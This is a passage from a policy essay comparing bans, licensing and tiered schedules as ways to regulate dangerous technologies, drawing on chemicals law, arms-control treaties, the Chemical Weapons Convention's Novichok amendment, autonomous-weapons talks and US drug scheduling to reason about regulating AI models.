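At e = 0.7, the ban prevents more harm than the conditions do but is still the worse policy, because it gives up the benefit without preventing enough additional harm to make up for it. If both policies removed 60 per cent of the risk, the ban would be worse by 19. When the two reduce risk equally, the ban is better only if the licence conditions are so expensive that c exceeds B + k. Few people would apply for such a licence, so the permission would effectively be a ban.

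The legislature should compare a ban with the best conditions it could impose, rather than with having no rule, as advocates of bans sometimes do. In this example, no rule yields 20 − 100 = −80, so even the weaker ban looks like a great improvement, but the best conditions do better still.

Different numbers can change which policy is better. If a substitute supplies most of the benefit, so that B falls to 5, the ban is better even at e = 0.7. If pL is 1,000, a ban needs to remove only about two percentage points more of the risk than conditions do to be the better choice. If pL is 40, permission is better even if everybody would obey a ban. And if half the danger comes from developers abroad, whom neither policy can reach, r falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the stronger ban's e falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The ban's advantage is then 0.15, which prevents an additional loss of only 15, so permission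 is better. A national ban is therefore harder to justify than an international one, even if everyone at home obeys it.

The model's weakest point is p. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000, so that a probability of one per cent gives the pL of 100 used above. With e at 0.9, an expert who puts the probability at half a per cent should prefer permission, and one who puts it at two per cent should prefer a ban. Nobody can currently say which expert is right. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate such risks, and some of the methods they review produce a range of risk levels instead of a single figure. Even a range of half a per cent to two per cent, which would be a respectable result for an unprecedented danger, wouldn't settle the choice.

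The model also leaves out what people might learn by waiting. A country that permits an activity learns more about its risks and can ban it later, unless the first disaster is irreversible or the technology has spread too widely to recall. A temporary ban keeps both options open for longer but delays some benefits.

Rights don't fit into the formula. A person who thinks governments must not score citizens on their social behaviour will not change their mind on hearing that scoring saves money, because they would say this benefit should not count.

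The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Under permission, the developer and its customers in the example gain 18, while bystanders bear an expected loss of 40. Under the weaker ban, bystanders lose 30 and taxpayers pay 1. Permission scores better under the formula, but bystanders would be better off with the ban. Compulsory insurance or strict liability could move some of the loss back to the developer, but only if the developer could pay, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

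### The case for bright lines

A *bright line* is a rule simple enough that anyone can tell whether somebody has crossed it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why such rules help people who cannot talk to each other. He asked a group of people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was a good choice mainly because each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*.

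In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the idea to the Second World War, when enemies who otherwise distrusted each other refrained from using gas against each other on European battlefields. Both sides could recognise a limit of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas under a limit of "some gas" each would have had to guess how much the other would accept, where and against whom.

Bright lines also resist gradual erosion. An agency that recalculates whenever somebody asks can end up far from its original limits through a series of small changes, as the United States did with chip exports. With e at 0.9 and r at 0.6, the formula supports a ban, but it supports permission if a developer persuades the agency that its safeguards remove 75 per cent of the risk instead of 60. Nobody can measure r that accurately, and the developer has far more money to spend on the argument than the bystanders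 do. A legislature that expects this pressure may reasonably decide once and refuse to reopen the question, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.

One objection to bright lines is that they may be drawn in the wrong place. In 1899, states at The Hague renounced projectiles that spread poisonous gas. In 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters on the ground, which the wording did not cover. The case supports prohibiting the danger itself (gas) rather than one way of delivering it, so it counts against careless drafting more than against bright lines.

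A more serious objection is that a government under threat may abandon even a clear line, as five European countries did when they moved to leave the landmine treaty. Supporters can reply only that clear lines make leaving public. Those countries had to announce their withdrawal, whereas a government that had agreed to use mines "responsibly" could have reinterpreted the word without announcing anything.

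### The case against bans

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the full model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. If a legislature had shared that fear and banned any model more capable than GPT-2, it would have banned nearly every language model that people use today. The example is worrying because the caution was reasonable on the evidence available in 2019, so even a careful legislature could prohibit something mostly useful.

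Defenders of bans usually reply that a parliament can repeal a mistaken ban but cannot undo a catastrophe. This argument works best for narrow bans on very severe dangers, where the benefits lost are small. But a mistaken ban can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient who needed a drug that AI would have helped to discover. Repeal can take decades, because the people who would have benefited often don't know who they are.

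Bans can also lead people to hide an activity. When the United States prohibited alcohol in 1920, many drinkers turned to illegal bars, where no inspector checked the liquor and some of it was poisonous. Similarly, an AI developer that has broken an absolute ban by training a model has a strong reason to delete an alarming test result, while a licensed developer has a reason to report it if the agency will help fix the problem.

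However, a ban makes inspection simpler. An inspector who finds the flaw-finding model on a company's servers doesn't have to work out whether the company is using it properly, because having it at all is a breach. A licence can also give a firm cover for work the licence doesn't allow.

How much activity a ban drives underground depends on how well outsiders can detect it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The factories had hidden their production from inspectors, but scientists could still detect the gas. They could not find a secret AI model this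 way, because it releases nothing comparable into the air.

### Restriction, authorisation and essential uses

A legislature can also combine prohibition and permission. These mixed forms differ mainly in who has to prove what.

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, adopted in 2006, has two procedures. Under the first, *restriction*, a chemical stays legal until the authorities act. A member state or the EU's chemicals agency must show that the chemical poses an unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action. The EU may then ban it entirely or only in certain products, as it did with lead in jewellery.

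Under *authorisation*, the EU puts a "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer, on a list with a cut-off date. After that date, nobody may use the substance without approval for a specific purpose. To get approval, a company must show that it can control the risk adequately. If it can't, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The EU reviews each approval after a set period.

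The second procedure puts a burden on applicants, because doubt about whether alternatives are available counts against them. In 2016, the European Commission authorised a company to sell two lead-based pigments for uses that included road markings. Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were unavailable. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2021.

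Authorisation becomes hard to manage when many firms apply. In 2023, partly because of the number of applications, the Commission asked the chemicals agency to prepare a restriction on chromium trioxide, which companies use for metal plating. A restriction sets one rule for everyone, so regulators don't have to judge each plating workshop separately.

The Montreal Protocol starts from a ban and exempts only essential uses. Under criteria its members agreed on in 1992, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. The user must also have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce emissions, and existing stocks must be insufficient. A government applies on behalf of its users, a panel of experts reviews the application, and the members decide together.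 The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug. As manufacturers developed inhalers with other propellants, governments had less and less reason to apply, and the exemptions ended.

| Form | Position before anyone acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Legal | The authorities must show an unacceptable risk |
| Authorisation | Illegal after the cut-off date | The applicant must show adequate control, or that benefits outweigh risks and no suitable alternative exists |
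| Essential-use exemption | Illegal | The government that applies must show an essential need and no feasible alternative |
| Absolute ban | Illegal | A prosecutor must show that the activity took place, and nobody can apply for an exception |

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the probability of disaster is between half a per cent and two per cent, an agency could not show that the flaw-finding model poses an unacceptable risk, and its developer could not show that the risk is acceptable. The model would therefore be legal under restriction, where the agency bears the burden, but illegal under authorisation, where the developer does. There is a good case for putting the burden on developers of frontier models, because they hold the test results and can run more tests. The case is weaker for a small firm that has built a product on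 another company's model and cannot examine how that model works.

The Montreal criteria would suit a capability that is dangerous in general but hard to replace for a few uses. A legislature could ban the flaw-finding model but let some teams, such as those that protect hospitals and power grids, use it until safer tools could do the same work. It would then have to make sure those teams kept the model secure.

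### Which arms bans have held

Weapons law has the longest record of attempts to ban technology. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed cases from ancient prohibitions on poison to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, building on earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. They count an agreement as successful if it restrained what states did, even if there were some violations. They conclude that success depends on whether states want the agreement and whether they can make it work. Whether states want it depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems. Whether they can make it work depends on how clear the agreement is, whether states can comply and check that others do, and how many states must cooperate.

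Complete bans have generally lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, for example, states agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first making sure their crews were safe. But a submarine on the surface is easy to sink and has no room for a rescued crew, so navies that began the war with some restraint soon abandoned it. Limits on bombing cities failed in a similar way. Scharre and Lamberth think that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have done better.

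That last suggestion is doubtful, because submarines and bombers were extremely useful, while several of the weapons that states banned completely, such as exploding bullets, were not. Whether states complied because the rule was simple or because their generals could do without the weapon can't be determined from the record. Chemical weapons are better evidence, because they have some military value (even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks), yet most states have complied with the ban.

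Some complete bans are also less simple than they look. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty bans its members from using such weapons under any circumstances, but its definition excludes weapons that scatter fewer than ten smaller explosives if each can, among other things, detect a single target and destroy itself. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the drafters wanted the stigma of a total prohibition and put the compromises in the treaty's details. Complicated rules have also worked in US-Soviet treaties, where only two parties had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime.

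Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference to whether states kept it. States broke binding treaties in both world wars but have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which has limited exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons since 1985. Fear of retaliation mattered more. In the Second World War, Germany never used gas against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. This is discouraging for limits on AI capabilities that a country could build secretly, because rivals can't retaliate against a breach they don't know about.

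The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is one of the clearest successes. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It does not cover blindness that other military lasers cause by accident, and it allows "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the protocol's success to this narrow scope, since a dazzler can stop an enemy soldier about as well as a blinding laser, which made B in the formula small.

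The protocol also defines the weapon by its purpose, which its drafters could do before they knew how lasers would develop. Scharre and Lamberth recommend this approach for other new technologies, because technical details go out of date. It would work for a model trained specifically to attack power grids, but badly for the flaw-finding model, whose developer could truthfully say it was meant for defence.

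### Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

The main current attempt in arms control to combine a ban with conditions concerns autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines them as weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without human intervention. Sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that matches a general profile, such as the heat and shape of a tank, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike or when. Landmines fit this definition, as do the guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

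The ICRC proposes prohibiting weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain, such as those that keep learning after activation. It would permit armed forces to use the rest only against certain types of target, for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present. A human would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off, or the weapon would have to disable itself.

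The tiers depend on how well conditions work. A warship or a radar is a military target by its nature and will still be one when the weapon fires. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, so the ICRC would not allow autonomous attacks on it. A soldier can surrender or be wounded in seconds, and the ICRC doubts that any realistic conditions would let a machine detect this reliably.

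States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could stay active. Most then decided that these conditions did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC would prefer not to repeat this process with autonomous weapons. It argues that the most successful bans, including the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had widely adopted the weapon. Many autonomous weapons are already in wide use.

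Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. In March 2026 the chair of the CCW's expert group said progress on a framework was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026, Reuters). By then the group had provisionally agreed on a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines the weapons by capability, as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

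By the summer the group had a draft with both prohibitions and conditions. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, along with its requirements for human control and realistic testing. But the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and it no longer limited attacks to objects that are military by nature, as an earlier version had. The remaining prohibitions were close to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC proposed a ban on weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the wording that defines an anti-personnel mine.

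The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating one.

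The members agreed to keep talking and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that at about two in the morning on the final night, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the ICRC (2026) also regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

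Much of the argument in Geneva was about whether the result would be legally binding. If Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal status matters less than clarity, the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may be the more damaging change, because the members no longer have an agreed commitment to prohibit anything.

Supporters of the two tiers could pursue them outside the CCW, which works by consensus. In 1996, states dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines began negotiating outside it and completed the mine ban a year later. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. Crootof argues that a ban is hard to call successful if the countries that make or use the weapon stay out, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problem. Even so, the ICRC reports that far fewer people have fallen victim to mines since the ban.

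## Combining a general ban with tiered lists: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, but all three belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its drafters could not simply ban an object, as the landmine treaty does, because many chemicals that armies have used as weapons also have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water.

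The drafters therefore combined a general ban, which depends on the holder's purpose, with three schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, regardless of its origin or method of production, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is called the *general-purpose criterion*.

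The treaty lists the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals and forbids all others. People may hold the chemicals for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine, and for protection against chemical weapons. Armed forces may use them where their toxicity doesn't matter, as in rocket fuel, and police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control. The diplomats who negotiated the treaty in the 1980s were thinking mainly of wars between states, so a list of forbidden purposes might well have left out the murder of one person with a toxic chemical in a perfume bottle.

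The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check a holder's stated purpose against the chemicals it has. A waterworks can easily explain several tonnes of chlorine, but not a kilogram of sarin, a nerve agent that has no role in treating water.

Article I forbids members to make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. But the treaty defines these weapons partly by purpose, so whether a chemical is banned depends on its intended use. Police may use tear gas on rioters, for example, but an army that uses the same gas as a method of warfare breaks the treaty.

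Governments have sometimes disagreed about what the exceptions cover. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 120 hostages. The convention's members argued for years about whether the exception for law enforcement covered such chemicals. In 2021, they voted that police could not spray people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

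The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended as a weapon counts as one, even if it isn't on the Convention's schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, likewise warns that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, but using it as a weapon still breaches the Convention. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018.

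### How a chemical gets onto a schedule

Almost every chemical factory handles something toxic, so inspectors could not decide where to look first from the general ban alone. They use the schedules to set priorities.

States must consider the annex's criteria for each schedule when deciding where a chemical belongs. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, or that otherwise pose a high risk. For example, a chemical may be toxic enough to serve as a weapon, closely resemble a chemical already on the schedule, or need only one more production step to become one. A Schedule 1 chemical should also have little or no permitted use.

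Schedule 2 covers chemicals that companies do not produce in large commercial quantities and that pose a significant risk because of their toxicity or their importance in making other listed chemicals. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or otherwise pose a risk, but that companies may produce in large quantities. The wording about toxicity weakens across the schedules, from properties that "would" enable a chemical's use as a weapon in Schedule 1 to "could" in Schedule 2 and "might" in Schedule 3.

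Sarin and phosgene show how the criteria separate two lethal chemicals. The OPCW's *The Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals*, an annotated version of the lists, places sarin in Schedule 1 and phosgene in Schedule 3. Both have been used as weapons. Phosgene probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and Iraq used sarin in the 1980s. Sarin is much more toxic, but phosgene is toxic enough to meet the toxicity criterion. The main difference is that sarin has almost no peaceful use, while manufacturers use millions of tonnes of phosgene a year to make plastics and pesticides. In the formula for choosing whether to ban or permit, the benefit B is close to zero for sarin and very large for phosgene.

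### Quantities, declarations and exemptions

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, places the strictest limits on Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

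Production normally happens at a single small-scale facility in each country, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. Further sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it, but this exemption doesn't cover protective work.

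The medical exemption has practical importance. Doctors have treated lymphoma with one of the nitrogen mustards in Schedule 1 since the 1940s.

A member country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on, and both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. This notice period proved too strict for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in tiny amounts for diagnostic tests. Since 1999, a country sending five milligrams or less of it for medical or diagnostic purposes has only had to give notice by the time of the transfer.

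For the other schedules, what a company must do depends on how much it handles in a year.

| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures come from the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). They apply to any site that produces, processes or consumes the chemicals, while the Schedule 3 figures apply only to production. The OPCW chooses at random which of the larger Schedule 3 sites to inspect, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

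Governments turn these duties into national law. Britain, for example, runs a licensing system for Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. A British laboratory may therefore work with sarin if it has a licence, even though the underlying treaty is a ban.

Some factories that handle no listed chemicals must also declare what they do. According to inspection guidance from the UK government (2016), plants making unlisted organic chemicals are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". A dye plant, for example, might have equipment that could also make chemical weapons. This part of the treaty works much like a capability rule, since inspectors visit a plant because of what it could produce.

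### The Novichok amendment

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter were found poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. The poison also harmed two police officers. In late June, two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same chemical. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed during the Cold War, and accused Russia of the attack. Russia denied the attack and denied ever having researched such agents.

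The schedules did not list any Novichok by name. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not ask negotiators to list them, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of poison. The former Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov later published some of the structures in a book. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could not verify the published claims, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022).

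The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018. Russia submitted a rival package of five proposals on 30 November. It covered a few members of the same two families, as well as carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Each side was partly asking the OPCW to list chemicals that the other side's scientists had studied.

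Under the treaty, the OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation, which becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days. On 14 January 2019, the council recommended the joint proposal. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February, the council rejected the Russian package, largely because OPCW staff had concluded that one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

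Russia objected to the joint proposal on 9 April, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package. Both proposals therefore went to the annual conference of all members. Russia suggested merging them, but the joint proposal's three sponsors refused. In September, Russia dropped the disputed part of its package, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. They were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

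### Broad families and missing relatives

The joint proposal used a *family definition*, which covers every item that shares a stated structure, including items nobody has made yet. Kelle estimates that the proposal's two families contain about 300 billion possible chemicals, not counting several kinds of variation. Russia's rival version of the same two families covered seven chemicals.

Russia reasonably objected that the broad definitions would probably include some chemicals that were not very toxic. But the extra coverage would affect hardly anyone, because the OPCW's advisers had found no commercial source or current use for any of the chemical families they reviewed. A similarly broad definition would be much more disruptive if it covered common medicines, which is a common problem with drug schedules.

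Family definitions are also harder to apply. A chemist can compare a molecule with the definition, but Kelle points out that many of the people who enforce the treaty are not chemists and prefer a list of names. Each known chemical also has its own registry number, but the OPCW's scientific advisers warn against relying on these numbers alone, because a slightly altered form of a listed chemical may have a different number or none.

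The amendment added four entries. Entries 13 and 14 cover the two large Novichok families, entry 15 is a single Novichok from Russia's package, and entry 16 covers two families of carbamates. In April 2020, before the changes took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz identified three gaps. They wanted to extend entry 15 to the whole family around that chemical, add another Novichok family that Mirzayanov had described, and survey the many carbamates that remained unlisted.

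In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. The OPCW reported that the agent combined structural features of entries 14 and 15. That description fits the unlisted Novichok family, which Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended adding four months earlier. Kelle concludes more broadly that no list will ever be complete.

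### What listing the agents changed

The Salisbury, Amesbury and Navalny poisonings all involved chemicals that were unlisted at the time, but all three were illegal. Under the general-purpose criterion, poisoning people with a Novichok had been a breach of the treaty since it took effect in 1997.

Listing the agents mainly changed what governments had to declare. Before June 2020, a government laboratory could keep the Salisbury agent for defensive research without declaring it under Schedule 1 or counting it towards the one-tonne limit. Listing also gave the OPCW a reason to collect reference data, which help its laboratories recognise the agents in samples. But the new duties did not apply to facilities that a country had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz note that in April 2018 Russia announced plans to demolish the institute at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks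 were first developed. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia never had to declare the site.

Neither the general ban nor the lists made Russia cooperate. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with long documents that did not answer them, according to Kelle, and accused several European countries of misusing the treaty. The treaty lets a member request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, but the 45 countries did not request one. Kelle doubted that an inspection would have proved who was responsible, and expected it to divide the members further. The wording of the ban was clear in this case, so a better definition would not have helped.

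Kelle suggested that members use their May 2023 review conference to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion and make clear that it covers more than wars between states. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

### Chemicals that AI might find first

AI systems that design molecules could make the gaps in the schedules easier to exploit. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the report of a 15-member working group that studied the problem in 2025. It found that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools that plan how to make a chemical might also find routes that use only unlisted ingredients. The group called such gaps "blind spots" in the inspection system.

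The group cites an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model produced tens of thousands of candidates that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. Turning such a prediction into a weapon is much harder, because making a nerve agent has traditionally required hard-won practical skill as well as ingredients and equipment. The group expects AI planning tools and automated laboratories to reduce the need for that skill.

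Automation could also weaken some existing detection methods. Customers of a "cloud laboratory" send instructions over the internet, and robots at the company's site carry out the experiment. These customers may never buy a chemical or touch any equipment, so officials who track purchases would see only part of what was happening.

The general ban still covers unlisted chemicals, so a poison newly invented by an AI system is a chemical weapon as soon as somebody intends to hurt people with it. But such violations are hard to detect, because declarations and routine inspections depend largely on the lists.

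The group made sixteen recommendations. It wants the OPCW to explore using AI to map chemicals similar to known agents, so that inspectors can prepare to detect them. It also wants the OPCW to keep a current list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that don't verify users' identities. For national authorities, it recommends a set of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries or rapid work on new precursors without a legitimate reason.

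A catalogue of promising unlisted nerve agents would be useful to a poisoner, and publishing them as new schedule entries would raise the same worry that kept Novichoks off the lists in the 1990s. The group suggests that AI predictions could help identify candidates for future amendments, but it does not recommend that members amend the schedules now.

Some of the proposals deal with more routine problems. About 90 countries submit declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and OPCW staff have to enter the data manually. The group recommends an AI system to digitise the declarations, with experts checking the results. This would make it easier to notice when one country's declared exports of a chemical don't match another's declared imports.

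The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as the group acknowledges. It can encourage companies to verify their users, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test models before release, but it can't require any of this.

### Applying the two layers to AI

A legislature could copy the treaty's structure. For the flaw-finding model, a general ban might prohibit building, keeping or running any AI system in order to break into computers without their owners' consent. A schedule could then list the kinds of model that developers must register and let inspectors test. Nobody could escape the ban by building a model too new to be on the schedule, and an agency could update the schedule without reopening the debate over what to ban.

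The general ban would be harder to enforce for models than for chemicals, because it is hard to tell from a model what its holder intends to do with it. A tonne of sarin is evidence of a weapons programme, since no hospital or laboratory needs that much. The number of copies of a model reveals almost nothing about their intended use, because a bank's security team and a criminal gang each need only one, and the two files may be identical.

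Inspectors would have to infer purpose from other evidence. For example, they would have reason to suspect a developer that had fine-tuned its model on the control software of a foreign power grid. Instructions to the model and logs of its targets could also reveal a purpose, but they exist only once somebody has started using it, and a criminal gang is unlikely to keep incriminating logs. In practice, a general ban based on purpose would often work as a ban on uses, taking effect only after use had begun.

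The schedules would also be hard to adapt to general-purpose AI models, because these have so many legitimate users. Schedule 1 is manageable because very few people have a good reason to hold sarin, so a country can keep most production at one site. Millions of people may use the same AI model for homework, accounting or programming.

The treaty's criteria would also put a model in the wrong tier if it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but nearly everyone used it for ordinary work. The model could not meet the Schedule 1 criterion of having little or no permitted use, so it would fall under Schedule 3, which covers chemicals such as phosgene and has the lightest controls. The treaty can safely leave out factories that make less than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, but no similar threshold would work for models, because anyone with one copy can make more.

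One solution would be to put different versions of a model in different tiers. A version without safeguards could go in the strictest tier, since only testers and a few defensive teams would need it, while the public could use a version that refuses dangerous requests. This would work only if the developer kept the weights secure, since anyone who had them could remove the refusals.

The treaty's treatment of versatile chemical plants may be a better precedent for general-purpose models. Inspectors can visit these plants even if the owners aren't suspected of anything and the plants have never made a listed chemical. A similar rule could open every sufficiently capable model to inspection, whatever its developer intended it for. Inspecting models would be harder, however, because a chemical inspector can compare a plant's pipes and vessels with its declaration, but nobody can tell what a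 model can do by looking at its weights.

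## Writing definitions that near-copies cannot escape: drug scheduling

Many more chemists have made a living by inventing recreational drugs than by inventing nerve agents. When a government bans a drug by name, a manufacturer can alter the molecule slightly and sell the result as a "legal high" until the government bans that too. The EU's drugs agency received first reports of 24 substances from its members in 2009, 101 in 2014 and 47 in 2024, by which time it was monitoring more than 1,000. A first report shows only that a laboratory found the substance somewhere, so these counts don't measure how many people took the drugs.

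Legislators have tried to cover these near-copies in four ways: listing their names, describing chemical families, banning whatever resembles a listed drug, and banning anything that has a certain effect on the mind.

### The American schedules

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. Heroin and fentanyl both have a high potential for abuse, but heroin is in Schedule I and fentanyl is in Schedule II because fentanyl has an accepted medical use in the United States, as a painkiller, and heroin has none. Cocaine is also in Schedule II because surgeons use it as a local anaesthetic. Schedules III to V cover drugs with accepted medical uses and progressively less potential for abuse, such as ketamine, diazepam (Valium) and some cough medicines that contain codeine.

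Doctors can prescribe drugs in Schedules II through V, but people may make or possess a Schedule I drug only for federally approved research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). Congress left alcohol and tobacco out of the act, so the schedules do not rank all drugs by danger.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add, move or remove a drug after considering eight factors:

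1. its potential for abuse
2. the scientific evidence about its effects on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious the abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. how likely it is to cause dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules.

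The act gives these factors no weights and sets no passing score. Several of them also require a record of abuse, which a drug that appeared last month doesn't have.

Before the DEA starts the process, it must ask the health department for a scientific evaluation. The department's medical findings bind the DEA, which can't schedule a drug if the department recommends against it. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the two agencies agreed in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. The ordinary procedure can take years, but in an emergency the DEA can schedule a substance for two years, with a possible third, after considering only factors 4 to 6.

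### Banning whatever is similar

Congress tried to cover unlisted drugs with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The act defines an *analogue* using two conditions. The first is a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The second is a similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, whether actual or only claimed or intended by the seller. Courts treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it. The act's grammar leaves it unclear whether a substance must meet both conditions. The Congressional Research Service describes them as alternatives, but in the leading case, *McFadden v. United States*, the government accepted that it had to prove both.

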